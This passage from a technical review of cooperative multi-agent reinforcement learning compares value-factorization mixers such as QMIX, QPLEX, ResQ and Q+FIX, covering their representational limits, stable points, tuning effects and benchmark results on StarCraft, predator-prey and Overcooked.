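Here f can be any function that is zero when all advantages are zero and negative otherwise, such as their sum. The mixer reproduces a given team value if b is the maximum of that value and w is D/f. In the example, f is −2 when both agents play A, so w is 3, and f is −1 when only one does, so w is 7.

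This leads to a family of methods called QFIX, which extend an existing mixer. QFIX-sum starts from VDN and uses the sum of advantages as f. QFIX-mono starts from QMIX and uses the mixer's output for the chosen actions minus its output for the agents' best actions. QFIX-lin has one weight per agent and resembles a simplified QPLEX.

In practice, Baisero and colleagues use an additive form, Q+FIX, which keeps the original mixer's output and learns a correction:

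Q_tot = Q_old + w · (Q_old − max Q_old) + b, with w > −1.

It can represent the same functions but performs much better. If w and b are both zero, the result is the original mixer, so training can start close to VDN or QMIX and add what they cannot represent.

### What the weights depend on

These proofs allow for partial observability. Each utility depends on one agent's history, while the weights and the offset depend on the histories of all agents. Implementations often compute the weights and offset from the state instead, which changes what the mixer can represent.

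If the weights depend on both the joint history and the state, IGM still holds. The class is also complete after averaging over the states that are possible given the history. The proof uses weights that do not depend on the state.

If the weights and the offset depend only on the state, IGM holds but completeness is lost. The example of the marine and the enemy behind a hill, which may be weak or strong, shows why. When the marine knows which enemy it faces, its best value is 4 for advancing on a weak one or 0 for holding against a strong one, so the offset must be 4 in the first state and 0 in the second. When it thinks a weak enemy is only 25% likely, the average offset is 1, but its best action is to hold, which is worth 0. The advantage terms can't correct this difference because they are all zero for the best action.

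Baisero and colleagues nevertheless used state-only weights in their experiments, to match the standard QPLEX code. Their results in partially observable tasks such as StarCraft therefore come from mixers without the full completeness guarantee.

### ResQ: a correction that can only lower values

ResQ, which Shen, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a correction to a monotonic mixer. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives its team value as

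Q_tot(τ, u) = Q_mon(τ, u) + mask(τ, u) · Q_res(τ, u), with Q_res ≤ 0.

The mask is 0 for the agents' current choice û and 1 for every other joint action. The monotonic part is highest at û, where the mask removes the correction. Everywhere else the correction can only lower the team value, so û keeps the highest value. The monotonic part is therefore an upper bound on the team value. QTRAN uses the same kind of bound, but ResQ builds it into the network instead of enforcing it with penalties, and uses a monotonic mixer instead of a sum.

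For the payoff matrix with entries 2, 1, 1 and 8, the monotonic part can be 8 if both agents play B and 7 otherwise. Adding corrections of −5, −6 and −6 to the three 7s then gives the exact payoffs.

### Stuck with the right answer in reach

Tao and colleagues tested QPLEX and ResQ for stable points, which are joint actions that the agents keep choosing once they prefer them. They gave two example payoffs where QPLEX has three stable points, only one of which is the best joint action. QMIX easily finds the best joint action in one of these examples.

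The 2 × 2 payoff from above shows how this can happen. Suppose the data are uniform and both agents currently prefer A. QPLEX must then give the highest team value to both playing A, although both playing B pays more. The closest fit is:

| Joint action | Payoff | Closest fit while both prefer A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, B | 8 | 5 | −3 |

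The squared error is 18, compared with 0 for the exact representation. To reach the exact representation, at least one agent must first rate A and B equally. The error at that point is at least 28.7, so gradient descent with small steps won't cross the barrier.

A monotonic mixer doesn't face this barrier. If both agents rank A first, its best fit gives all four joint actions a value of 3, with an error of 34. Raising the value of both playing B reduces the error immediately. QPLEX gets stuck because it can fit the two payoffs of 1 exactly. This lowers the error of the wrong choice, so switching away from it increases the error more.

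In the stuck fit, the weights for both agents playing B are close to zero, so the error of −3 on that joint action hardly changes the utilities of B. This may help explain why the QPLEX and Q+FIX code blocks the gradient through the advantages. Baisero and colleagues report that blocking it improves performance significantly but that nobody fully understands why. They suggest that extreme weights would otherwise distort the agents' gradients.

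In this example, blocking the gradient lets the full error reach the utilities, so A's utility falls, B's rises, and the agents can switch away from the poor choice. Tao and colleagues differentiate through the advantages to derive their conditions for a stable point, so those conditions don't apply to this version. The pressure to switch also depends on exploration, and is about 200 times weaker at an epsilon of 0.05 than with uniform data because the agents rarely both play B.

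### ResQ can lose the best joint action

ResQ has the opposite problem. Tao and colleagues proved that the best joint action is its only stable point, but that it is only weakly stable: among equally good fits, some keep the agents on it and others don't. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the agents have found B, so that the mask removes the correction there:

| Joint action | Payoff | Fit that keeps B: monotonic part, correction | Fit that loses B: monotonic part, correction |
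|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 7, −5 | 9, −7 |
| A, B | 1 | 7, −6 | 9, −8 |
| B, A | 1 | 7, −6 | 9, −8 |
| B, B | 8 | 8, none | 8, none |

Both fits reproduce every payoff, so both have zero loss. But in the second, both agents have switched to A. The mask then moves to that joint action, whose team value jumps from 2 to 9. Training has to correct this new error before the agents can return to B.

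Tao and colleagues' proof assumes that training may end at any fit with the lowest loss. If gradient descent reached the first fit exactly, it would stay there because the gradient is zero. But nothing would return it to that fit after a disturbance, and in longer tasks the targets keep changing.

### What happened in experiments

Tao and colleagues found that every method did well in predator-prey when there was no penalty for hunting alone. As the penalty rose to 2 and then 5, QPLEX and QTRAN learned to avoid hunting and earned about zero reward, while ResQ's results fluctuated strongly. Too little exploration may explain part of the failure, since epsilon fell to its final value within 50,000 steps. When epsilon fell over 1 million steps instead, even QMIX learned to hunt at a penalty of 2, though not at 5.

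In their SMAC comparison, QPLEX and QTRAN each had the best final win rate in one scenario, but QPLEX was among the worst in three scenarios and QTRAN in five. ResQ and QMIX were each best in three scenarios and among the worst in one. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) also describe QTRAN and QPLEX as often unstable or too complex in practice.

Baisero and colleagues compared three versions of their simpler mixer, Q+FIX, with VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on nine scenarios from SMACv2, where the unit types vary at random, with five runs per scenario. They report that Q+FIX had the best overall results. QPLEX did very well in some scenarios but became unstable in two others, and Q+FIX avoided this instability. QPLEX earned more reward than QMIX and VDN on average, but won fewer battles.

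Q+FIX's gain over QMIX did not come from extra parameters. In battles with five Protoss units, enlarging QMIX's mixer from 38,000 to 166,000 parameters did not help, and a Q+FIX version with 29,000 parameters performed as well as one with 54,000.

They also tested Q+FIX on Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare meals, using five kitchen layouts and 20 runs each. The Q+FIX versions did best, significantly so in four layouts. But the agents can complete these tasks without coordinating closely, and VDN often did better than QMIX even though it can represent fewer functions. The results therefore don't show that Q+FIX did better because it can represent non-monotonic payoffs.

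### Parameters, tuning and run time

QPLEX has by far the largest mixer of the methods that Baisero and colleagues compared, while two versions of Q+FIX have smaller mixers than QMIX. These are the numbers of parameters for battles between equal teams of Protoss units:

| Mixer | 5 units per side | 10 units per side | 20 units per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
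| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |

Q+FIX-sum is small because it needs only two simple networks, one for w and one for b, with 64 hidden units each. These differences don't affect the agents after training.

QTRAN needs a joint value network, an offset network and weights for its two penalties. Q+FIX used the same training settings as the other methods on SMACv2. On Overcooked, it also needed a penalty to keep the correction small. Baisero and colleagues reduced this penalty to zero over the first 500,000 steps, or 10% of training.

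The reported run times are only rough ranges across all methods, 5 to 20 hours per run on SMACv2 and 15 to 60 minutes on Overcooked. The SMACv2 runs are slow mainly because the StarCraft simulation runs on the CPU, so a smaller mixer probably saves little time there.

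## What happens when the constraint is removed?

The simplest way to remove QMIX's constraint is to keep its network but delete the absolute value, so that the mixer's weights can have either sign. With enough hidden units, this mixer can represent any payoff as long as each agent's actions have different utilities, but it no longer guarantees IGM.

### What signed weights cost

The small mixer with two agents and two hidden units had two negative raw weights, which QMIX made positive. Suppose agent 1 has two actions with utilities 2 and −2, and agent 2 has two with utilities 0 and −1:

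| Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Team value, absolute weights | Team value, signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.43 |
| −2 | −1 | −1.02 | −0.58 |

If each agent takes its highest-utility action, the team ends up in the first row. With signed weights, the second row has a higher team value, so agent 2 should take the action it rates lower.

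The training target also becomes inaccurate. It should use the highest team value in the next state, which is 1.00 here, but running the mixer on each agent's top utility gives 0.71. To find the true maximum, the algorithm would have to run the mixer on every joint action. For the five marines, that means 248,832 evaluations for each next state instead of one.

Without the monotonicity constraint, an agent can rank its worst action highest even when the mixer fits every reward perfectly. Reversing the signs of all of agent 1's utilities and of its weights in the mixer leaves each product of weight and utility unchanged. All team values therefore stay the same, but agent 1 now ranks its actions in the opposite order.

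### Letting actors choose

The ranking stops mattering if something other than the utilities chooses the actions. In actor-critic methods, each agent has an actor, a network that maps the agent's history to an action. A critic, used only to train the actors, estimates the value of the joint action.

Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, used a QMIX-style mixer as the critic. Its target is r + γ Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′), where u′ consists of the actions that older copies of the actors choose in the next state, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for a maximum. As Amato points out, the critic can then be non-monotonic. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of mixer without breaking the way agents act:

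| Task | Free critic compared with monotonic critic |
|---|---|
| Continuous matrix game | found the optimum; the monotonic critic did not |
| Predator-prey with a penalty for lone attempts | learned to catch the prey; the monotonic critic learned nothing useful |
| Predator-prey without the penalty | similar |
| Easy SMAC scenarios | similar |
| Harder SMAC scenarios | significantly worse |

The unconstrained critic did better on the two tasks with deliberately non-monotonic payoffs. In the matrix game, two agents each choose a number. The reward rises along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a small punishment everywhere else. In the modified predator-prey task, three predators earn 10 if one touches the prey while another is close, and lose 1 if one touches it alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that removing the constraint makes the critic more difficult to learn on tasks like the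 harder battles.

Even with a perfect critic, the actors may not find the best joint action. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* describes a game in which two agents earn 10, 5 or 1 for matching actions and −30 for any mismatch. Suppose both currently take the action worth 5, and each shifts probability p to the action worth 10. The expected payoff is then 5 − 70p + 75p², which falls at first and exceeds 5 only when p is above 93%. Small gradient steps therefore keep both agents on the action worth 5.

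The monotonic mixer was not always the obstacle when QMIX failed. On bane_vs_bane, QMIX had trouble learning within 2 million steps, while Peng and colleagues reached a 100% win rate by combining the same kind of mixer with separate actors.

In *Revisiting the Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) removed the absolute value from two other actor-critic methods. Their own method, RMC, has a critic that takes the actors' action probabilities as inputs. VMIX has a mixer that combines each agent's estimate of how good its situation is, regardless of its next action. Without the constraint, RMC did significantly worse on SMAC and on a continuous predator-prey task, and VMIX learned more slowly on SMAC.

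Neither method needs monotonicity to choose actions, so the constraint must have helped learning. But the predator-prey task rewarded catches without punishing lone attempts. These ablations therefore don't show how much the constraint hurts performance when the payoff is strongly non-monotonic.

### QMIX against its successors, with the same care in tuning

Many later methods reported beating QMIX on SMAC. When Hu and colleagues looked at the code, they found that the methods also differed in training details that have nothing to do with the mixer. They therefore searched over the same details for all value-based methods:

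- the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes (Adam or RMSProp), and its learning rate
- the number of episodes in a batch and in the replay buffer
- how long epsilon takes to fall
- λ, which controls how many actual rewards enter the target before the network's own estimate takes over. At λ = 0 the target uses one reward, as in standard QMIX.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar search for the actor-critic methods, tuning the randomness of their policies instead of the epsilon schedule. They chose general settings on two scenarios, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and then tested nine methods on nine SMAC scenarios and a grid-based predator-prey task. The value-based methods used similar settings, including Adam, batches of 128 episodes, a buffer of 5,000 episodes and λ = 0.6. Eight copies of the game ran in parallel, and training lasted 10 million steps.

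The table gives median win rates in percent for six of the methods on the five hardest scenarios. The average covers all ten tasks:

| Method | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | corridor | 6h_vs_8z | MMM2 | 27m_vs_30m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 75 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 94.9 |
| QPLEX | 68 | 96 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| VDN | 43 | 98 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 91.2 |
| RMC | 75 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 93 | 84.0 |
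| Weighted QMIX | 6 | 96 | 78 | 23 | 0 | 67.4 |
| LICA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 29.2 |

QMIX had the highest average of the nine methods. Hu and colleagues see a trend in which results get worse as the constraint weakens, from QMIX through QPLEX and Weighted QMIX to LICA, an actor-critic method with an unconstrained critic. VDN doesn't fit this trend, since it has the strongest constraint but scored below QMIX. The methods also differ in many ways besides their constraints. Weighted QMIX ran with QMIX's settings, and most of its gap to QMIX comes from three scenarios. The RMC and VMIX ablations are better evidence because they changed only the absolute value.

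The table is more convincing as evidence that earlier comparisons may be unreliable. When Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately for each scenario, keeping the mixer monotonic, its best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z and from 3% to 85% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On 6h_vs_8z, reducing epsilon over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 increased the win rate by 38%, but training collapsed when the reduction took 1 million steps. Tuning effects this large can easily hide a real difference between two mixers or produce a misleading one.

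### Why might a restriction help?

Hu and colleagues argue that the constraint helps in "purely cooperative" tasks, roughly those in which raising one agent's utility never lowers another's. They state that a monotonic mixer can represent every such task. The argument is nearly circular, because the utilities are outputs of trained networks, not properties of the task. The proof also relies on the mixer being able to approximate any monotonic function, which the standard mixer cannot do.

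For SMAC they give a more concrete argument. One can credit damage to the unit that dealt it, divide the reward for a kill among the units nearby, and share the reward for victory equally. They reason that if rewards can be divided this way, the team value can be too. But a unit's share may depend on what the others do. For example, when two marines fire at an enemy that one shot would kill, the two share credit for only one shot's worth of damage.

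They also argue that the constraint shrinks the search space. Making a weight non-negative halves its range, so N such weights leave (1/2)^N of the original space. The standard mixer for five marines has 192 constrained weights, which leaves about 1 part in 10⁵⁸. But gradient descent doesn't search the space point by point, so this fraction is a poor guide to how much faster training becomes.

A more likely benefit of the constraint is that raising an agent's utility never lowers the estimated joint value, whatever the state. Without the constraint, the hypernetworks can give an agent's utility a positive weight in one state and a negative weight in the next. The agent's network then has to learn utilities whose meaning changes during a battle. This would slow learning even when an actor chooses the actions, although none of these experiments tests it directly.

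Hu and colleagues also suggest changing the reward instead of the mixer. In the three-action game with the payoff of 8, they replaced the penalty of −12 with −0.5. QMIX learned a value of 8.0 for both agents playing A and −0.3 for every other joint action, so it chose correctly. They conclude that some non-monotonic games merely have badly designed rewards. But the new game is still non-monotonic, since A is still the better reply to A and the worse reply to B. The smaller penalty only made the best joint action easier to learn. Designers can't change the penalty this way if it represents real harm, such as a collision between two robots.

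### A free mixer without actors

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Tianmeng Hu and colleagues removed the constraint from QMIX itself but still let each agent choose actions using its own utilities. Their full method makes two other changes.

The first replaces the maximum in the target. SARSA, an older relative of Q-learning, uses the action actually taken next:

y = r + γ Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′),

where u′ is the next joint action recorded in the replay buffer. This avoids the search over joint actions. The drawback is that u′ may be a random exploratory action or one that the current agents would no longer choose, and the method does not correct for this. It also averages over targets that look different numbers of steps ahead, using λ.

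The other change is a reward for novelty, called random network distillation. A fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the team receives a bonus proportional to the prediction error. The bonus's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps.

Hu and colleagues began with two one-step games, using epsilon-greedy exploration instead of purely random actions. Game A is the three-action game with 12 in place of 8. Game B pays 12 if both agents play A, 10 if at least one plays C, and 0 otherwise. The learned team values were:

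| Joint actions | Payoff | Free QMIX | QMIX | QPLEX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A:** both play A | 12 | 12.0 | −12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| only one plays A | −12 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −17.8 to −14.6 | −12.0 |
| neither plays A | 0 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 | −44.9 to −44.0 | 0.0 |
| *Payoff of the agents' choice* | | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| **Game B:** both play A | 12 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
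| at least one plays C | 10 | 10.0 | 4.1 to 10.0 | −789.9 to −347.0 | 10.0 |
| all others | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 6.9 | 0.0 |
| *Payoff of the agents' choice* | | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

*Beyond Monotonicity* counts QPLEX among the failures because most of its values are far from the payoffs. But QPLEX's agents still chose the best joint action in both games, as QTRAN's did, and only QMIX's agents chose wrongly. The games therefore show that an unconstrained mixer can succeed where QMIX fails, but not that it leads to better choices than the mixers designed to satisfy IGM.

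Game A is also easier than the original. Its best payoff is 12 instead of 8, so each of the three actions earns −4 on average against a random teammate, and A no longer looks worse than the others early in training. This can't explain the result in Game B, where C averages 10 and A only 7.3. Yet Hu, Harding and colleagues had found that their tuned QMIX learned the joint action worth 12 in a game that differs from Game B only in the payoff when both agents play B. QMIX's failure in such games evidently depends on how it is trained.

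In the larger tests, the full method clearly beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on the SMAC scenarios 3s_vs_5z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It also achieved the best final results on three tasks from the simulator Google Research Football. In one task, three players attack a defender and a goalkeeper, and the other two are counterattacks. Each result is an average over five runs.

### Removing the constraint alone

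The ablations change how one should interpret these gains:

| Version | Result on SMAC |
|---|---|
| Free mixer alone | very poor on tasks such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| QMIX with slower epsilon decay (500,000 steps instead of 50,000) | no improvement |
| QMIX with SARSA-style targets | no consistent improvement |
| QMIX with the novelty bonus | no consistent improvement; learning tended to slow down |
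| Free mixer with both additions | clearly better than QMIX on the three scenarios above |

Deleting the absolute value alone therefore did not produce the improvement. *Beyond Monotonicity* describes the constraint as "indeed beneficial in most cases". The gains came only when the unconstrained mixer also had SARSA-style targets and the novelty bonus. The separate tests suggest that these additions help the unconstrained mixer more than they help QMIX, which would make this a real interaction. A stricter comparison would give the monotonic mixer both additions at once and tune it as carefully as the unconstrained one.

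The full method did not win on every scenario. On 5m_vs_6m it learned more slowly than QMIX and reached about the same final performance. On MMM2, every method except QTRAN followed nearly the same curve, with the free mixer slightly behind QMIX. These two results and the ablations appear in an appendix of the longer version. The conference paper by Hu and colleagues, published at AAAI 2026, omits that appendix, so its readers see only the scenarios where the full method won, and don't learn that the free mixer failed when used alone.

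### Do wrong solutions correct themselves?

*Beyond Monotonicity* offers a theorem to explain the results. It covers solutions with zero loss in one-step games, meaning that the team value equals the payoff for every joint action. According to the theorem, such a solution is an unstable saddle point if the agents' separate choices are wrong. The loss would fall in at least one direction, so training would move away from the solution. Only solutions with the right choices would be stable.

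This theorem is false. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative, and a solution with zero loss is a global minimum.

The second derivatives confirm this. A saddle point would need a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, with a negative eigenvalue. Write μ(u) for the probability that the agents take joint action u, and ∇Q_tot(u) for the gradient of the team value with respect to the utilities. When all errors are zero, every term of the Hessian that contains an error vanishes, which leaves

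H = 2 Σ_u μ(u) ∇Q_tot(u) ∇Q_tot(u)ᵀ.

For any direction v, therefore,

vᵀHv = 2 Σ_u μ(u) (∇Q_tot(u) · v)² ≥ 0.

The formula also contains no difference between payoffs, so it can't favour right choices over wrong ones. The appendix's proof that correct solutions are stable arrives at a square of this kind, but the same steps would also give non-negative curvature at a wrong solution.

Free QMIX's solution to Game A yields a counterexample. One agent's utilities were 7.4 for A, −4.0 for B and −4.1 for C. If the signs of these utilities and of that agent's weights in the mixer are reversed, all nine team values still match the payoffs, but the agent now prefers C while its teammate plays A, and the team earns −12. Further training changes nothing, however much the agents explore, because every sample has an error of zero.

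The proof wrongly assumes that the payoff rises when one agent switches to its part in the best joint action. In Game A, if both agents play B and only one switches to A, the payoff falls from 0 to −12, so the agents would have to switch together to raise it.

The analysis also includes a gradient that Q-learning doesn't compute. In the analysis's model, changing the utilities lowers the loss partly by changing which joint actions the agents try, whereas QMIX treats the data in its replay buffer as fixed. Even if QMIX followed this extra gradient, the agents would shift towards joint actions with small errors, which need not have high payoffs.

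Under the test for stable points in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, every joint action is weakly stable if the mixer is sufficiently large and has no monotonicity constraint. Whichever joint action the agents currently choose, such a mixer can fit all payoffs exactly with utilities that rank it first, and equally well with utilities that don't. Because the loss doesn't determine which joint action the agents choose, the outcome depends on the starting weights and on the order in which the networks learn.

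### What else could explain the gains

Independently of the theorem, the experiments show that a team can learn well with a free mixer on several difficult tasks, so monotonicity isn't necessary for good results there. But they don't show that the agents' separate choices came to agree with the mixer. One could check this directly by sampling states from trained teams and counting how often the agents' combined choices have the highest team value. With five marines, this would take 248,832 evaluations per state, which is too many for every training step but feasible for a few hundred states.

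Better exploration is an alternative explanation. The football results improved slowly at first and then sharply, which *Beyond Monotonicity* interprets as an escape from saddle points. A team that rarely scores at first and then learns quickly from its first goals would produce a similar curve. Adding the novelty bonus to QMIX did not help consistently on SMAC, which suggests that exploration is not the whole explanation, but the text reports no such test for football.

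Part of the free mixer's advantage could also come from comparing it with a weaker version of QMIX. On the three SMAC scenarios where the free mixer won, the tuned QMIX of Hu, Harding and colleagues had median win rates of 100%, 100% and 75%, also after 10 million steps, which leaves little room for improvement on the first two. The two groups' numbers aren't strictly comparable, because their training set-ups may differ.

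As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the theorem and no independent replication of the experiments. The closest later work, an April 2026 analysis of stable points by Tao and colleagues, doesn't cite *Beyond Monotonicity* or test an unconstrained mixer as the sole basis for the agents' choices.

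## On which tasks has the constraint been shown to matter?

The constraint's effect is clearest in the predator-prey task, in which two hunters must act together to catch a prey. Researchers can raise the penalty for a hunter that tries alone, while leaving everything else unchanged, to find the point at which QMIX stops working. StarCraft, the usual test bed, doesn't give them this control.

### Predator-prey as the penalty rises

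*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares QMIX and its successors at penalties of 0, 2 and 5. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. The paper gives learning curves, which this table puts into words:

| Method | No penalty | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | learns to hunt | return near 0 | return near 0 |
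| QPLEX | learns to hunt | return near 0 | return near 0 |
| QTRAN | learns to hunt | return near 0 | return near 0 |
| ResQ | learns to hunt | fluctuates strongly | fluctuates strongly |
| Weighted QMIX | learns to hunt | adequate | fails |
| Multi-round method (MRVF) | learns to hunt | best | best |

Böhmer and colleagues had seen a similar decline in VDN, using eight runs per setting. VDN did as well as their method when lone attempts carried no penalty. As the penalty grew, VDN's results varied more between runs, and at a penalty of 1.5 it failed completely. At 2, QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning all had a return of zero.

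The results for QTRAN conflict. Böhmer and colleagues found that it could learn the task at a penalty of 2, though slowly. In *Weighted QMIX* it also succeeded at that penalty, but later than both weighted versions. In the newer comparison by Tao and colleagues, it failed at the same penalty. Tuning may explain the difference, because *Weighted QMIX* tested three settings for QTRAN's own penalties and two network sizes, whereas Tao and colleagues list one set of training settings for all methods. QPLEX failed at a penalty of 2 in both *Weighted QMIX* and the newer comparison.

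The constraint alone can't explain these failures. Weighted QMIX also trains its agents through a monotonic mixer, yet they learn to hunt at a penalty of 2. QPLEX's agents don't learn to hunt at that penalty, even though QPLEX has no monotonicity constraint. MADDPG and MASAC, two actor-critic methods whose critics can represent any interaction between agents, also failed in *Weighted QMIX*. Weighted QMIX's own agents no longer solved the task when either the weights or the unrestricted value network was removed.

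### Why a penalty of 2 is a borderline case

A single encounter shows why exploration matters so much here. Suppose two hunters stand next to a prey and each has six available actions. Let c be the probability that the partner tries to catch it. Trying then earns 10c − p(1 − c) on average. Doing anything else earns −pc, because the partner may try alone. Trying is better on average if

c > p / (10 + 2p).

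If the partner has stopped hunting, it tries only when exploration happens to pick that action, so c is epsilon divided by six:

| Penalty p | How often the partner must try | Epsilon this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than never | above 0 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 25% | impossible |

With the short schedule, epsilon drops below 0.86 after about 7,500 steps. That is fewer than 40 full-length episodes, and a single training batch contains 32. If epsilon falls over 1 million steps, the hunters have about 150,000 steps before it drops that low. The limit isn't sharp, because the replay buffer keeps early episodes for a while. Still, it fits the finding that the longer schedule let QMIX succeed at a penalty of 2 but not at 5. Tao and colleagues saw the same pattern when epsilon stayed at 1 throughout training. The exploration schedule can therefore explain QMIX's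 failure at 2, but not at 5.

Once exploration has faded, little pushes hunters who have given up to try again. Tao and colleagues analyze the case of two hunters who have both given up when the penalty is 2. The closest monotonic fit values a joint catch at −2 instead of 10, but this error of 12 barely affects the loss because both hunters try at once with a probability proportional to epsilon squared.

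Even at a penalty of 5, a monotonic mixer can represent the right choice. With random data from the single encounter, the closest monotonic fit ranks the attempt first for both hunters and has a squared error of 179, compared with 205 for the best fit in which both rank it last. But with a random partner, the attempt earns −2.5 on average and the alternatives −0.8, so training probably pushes the attempt down the ranking before it reaches the better fit. The full task has more hunters and many time steps, so these numbers are only a guide.

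### Letting the hunters coordinate as they act

Böhmer and colleagues avoid the problem with deep coordination graphs, or DCG, which give up separate action choices. A coordination graph links pairs of agents. The team value is the average of the agents' utilities plus the average of one payoff for each linked pair:

Q_tot = (1/n) Σ_i f_i(u_i) + (1/|E|) Σ_{i,j} f_ij(u_i, u_j),

where E is the set of links. The payoff for a pair can be high when both hunters try and low when only one does, so the penalties for lone attempts don't drag down the value of a joint catch. With no links, the formula reduces to VDN.

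An agent can no longer find its best action by looking at its own list, so linked agents exchange messages. For each action the receiver might take, the sender passes on the highest value it could contribute, taking into account the messages it has received from others. After several rounds, each agent adds up its messages and picks an action. Linking all eight hunters gives 28 pairs with 36 action combinations each, or 1,008 pair payoffs, compared with 1.7 million joint actions. The messages are certain to converge only in graphs without loops, although subtracting a constant from each message often makes them converge in other graphs too.

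At a penalty of 2, every run in which all pairs of hunters were linked found a near-optimal policy. When the graph was a ring, a line or a star, some runs did just as well and others had a return of zero. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early catches happened to involve hunters without a link. All pairs also had to share one payoff network, because the method learned far too slowly with a separate network for each pair.

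*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that learns how strongly agents should coordinate instead of fixing the links between them in advance. The method did best on a very similar task with eight predators. A central network that received all observations as one long input couldn't learn to catch prey when lone attempts were penalized, so pooling the information was evidently not enough without a structure that made coordination easy to learn.

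DCG's hunters communicate at every step, an advantage that QMIX's agents lack. The multi-round method also requires communication. As the penalty rose, the share of its final actions that came from the second round grew from 30% to nearly 50%.

Böhmer and colleagues used a second task to test the benefit of communication separately from the problem of penalties. Here one hunter can catch a prey alone, but a coin toss at each step decides whether a catch gives a reward of +1 or −1. The result appears only on an indicator in one corner of the grid, which a hunter must be close to see. Hunters trained with QMIX, VDN, QTRAN or independent learning have to find the corner and herd the prey there. With DCG, one hunter can watch the indicator while the others hunt, and the team earned far more reward. No mixer, however flexible, could close this gap as long as each agent acted only on its own observations.

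### The 2020 StarCraft study

QMIX became known for its results on SMAC. Rashid and colleagues compared it with VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA on all 14 scenarios, with five runs each. Every 10,000 steps they paused training and played 32 test battles without exploration, so each battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points. One run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card of the time.

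QMIX had the highest median win rate averaged over all scenarios. At its peak during training, it led by at least one test battle in eight of them. The details varied with difficulty:

- On the five easy scenarios, QMIX won more than 95% of battles. Independent Q-learning and COMA did poorly on four of them.
- Among the harder ones, QMIX and VDN levelled off at a similar win rate on 5m_vs_6m. On bane_vs_bane, independent learners easily found a winning strategy, while the other methods struggled and varied widely between runs.
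- On the five hardest, only QMIX made real progress, and only on two.

A scripted team that always attacked the nearest enemy together did rather badly, so the battles require more than concentrated fire.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Tuning by Hu, Harding and colleagues later raised QMIX's win rates sharply, so the earlier low scores on the hardest scenarios are weak evidence about the constraint's effect. Comparing numbers between papers is also risky because StarCraft II has changed, and *Weighted QMIX* warns that results from different versions of the game are not comparable.

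### What the mixer contributed

The study's ablations have aged better. Rashid and colleagues chose three scenarios, 3s5z, 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2, because QMIX beat VDN there by a wide margin, and then took the mixer apart:

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VDN-S | VDN plus a bias computed from the state | better than VDN, worse than QMIX |
| QMIX-NS | mixer weights no longer depend on the state, but the final bias does | very poor on 3s5z, better than VDN-S on the other two |
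| QMIX-Lin | one linear layer, weights still computed from the state | equal to QMIX on 3s5z, worse on the other two |
| QMIX-2Lin | two layers without the ELU between them | close to QMIX, slightly worse on 2c_vs_64zg |

The first two versions suggest that the state helps, and that it helps most when it sets the weights as well as the bias. This is less certain because Marchesini and colleagues found that random vectors can replace the state, so part of the benefit may come from the extra networks rather than the information in the state.

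The last two versions can represent the same functions, since both compute only weighted sums of the utilities, yet the one with two layers did much better. Rashid and colleagues confirmed the effect outside StarCraft by fitting random targets. Two linear layers reduced the error about as fast as the full mixer, and a single layer was slower. An extra layer can therefore speed up gradient descent even when it doesn't let the network represent more functions.

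The trained mixers were also nearly linear. In a sample 53-step battle on 2c_vs_64zg, the mixer was noticeably nonlinear only near the end. On 3s5z, it was nearly linear throughout. Larger networks didn't explain QMIX's advantage over VDN either. A deeper agent network helped VDN considerably on MMM2, but VDN still performed worse than QMIX with smaller agent networks.

In any one state, a weighted sum of utilities can represent only the payoffs that VDN's plain sum can. If weighted sums are nearly enough on these three scenarios, the ability to represent more complicated payoffs can't matter much there. QMIX's lead over VDN in these scenarios came mostly from state-dependent weights and a network that is easier to train.

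### Why one unit's choice rarely changes another's

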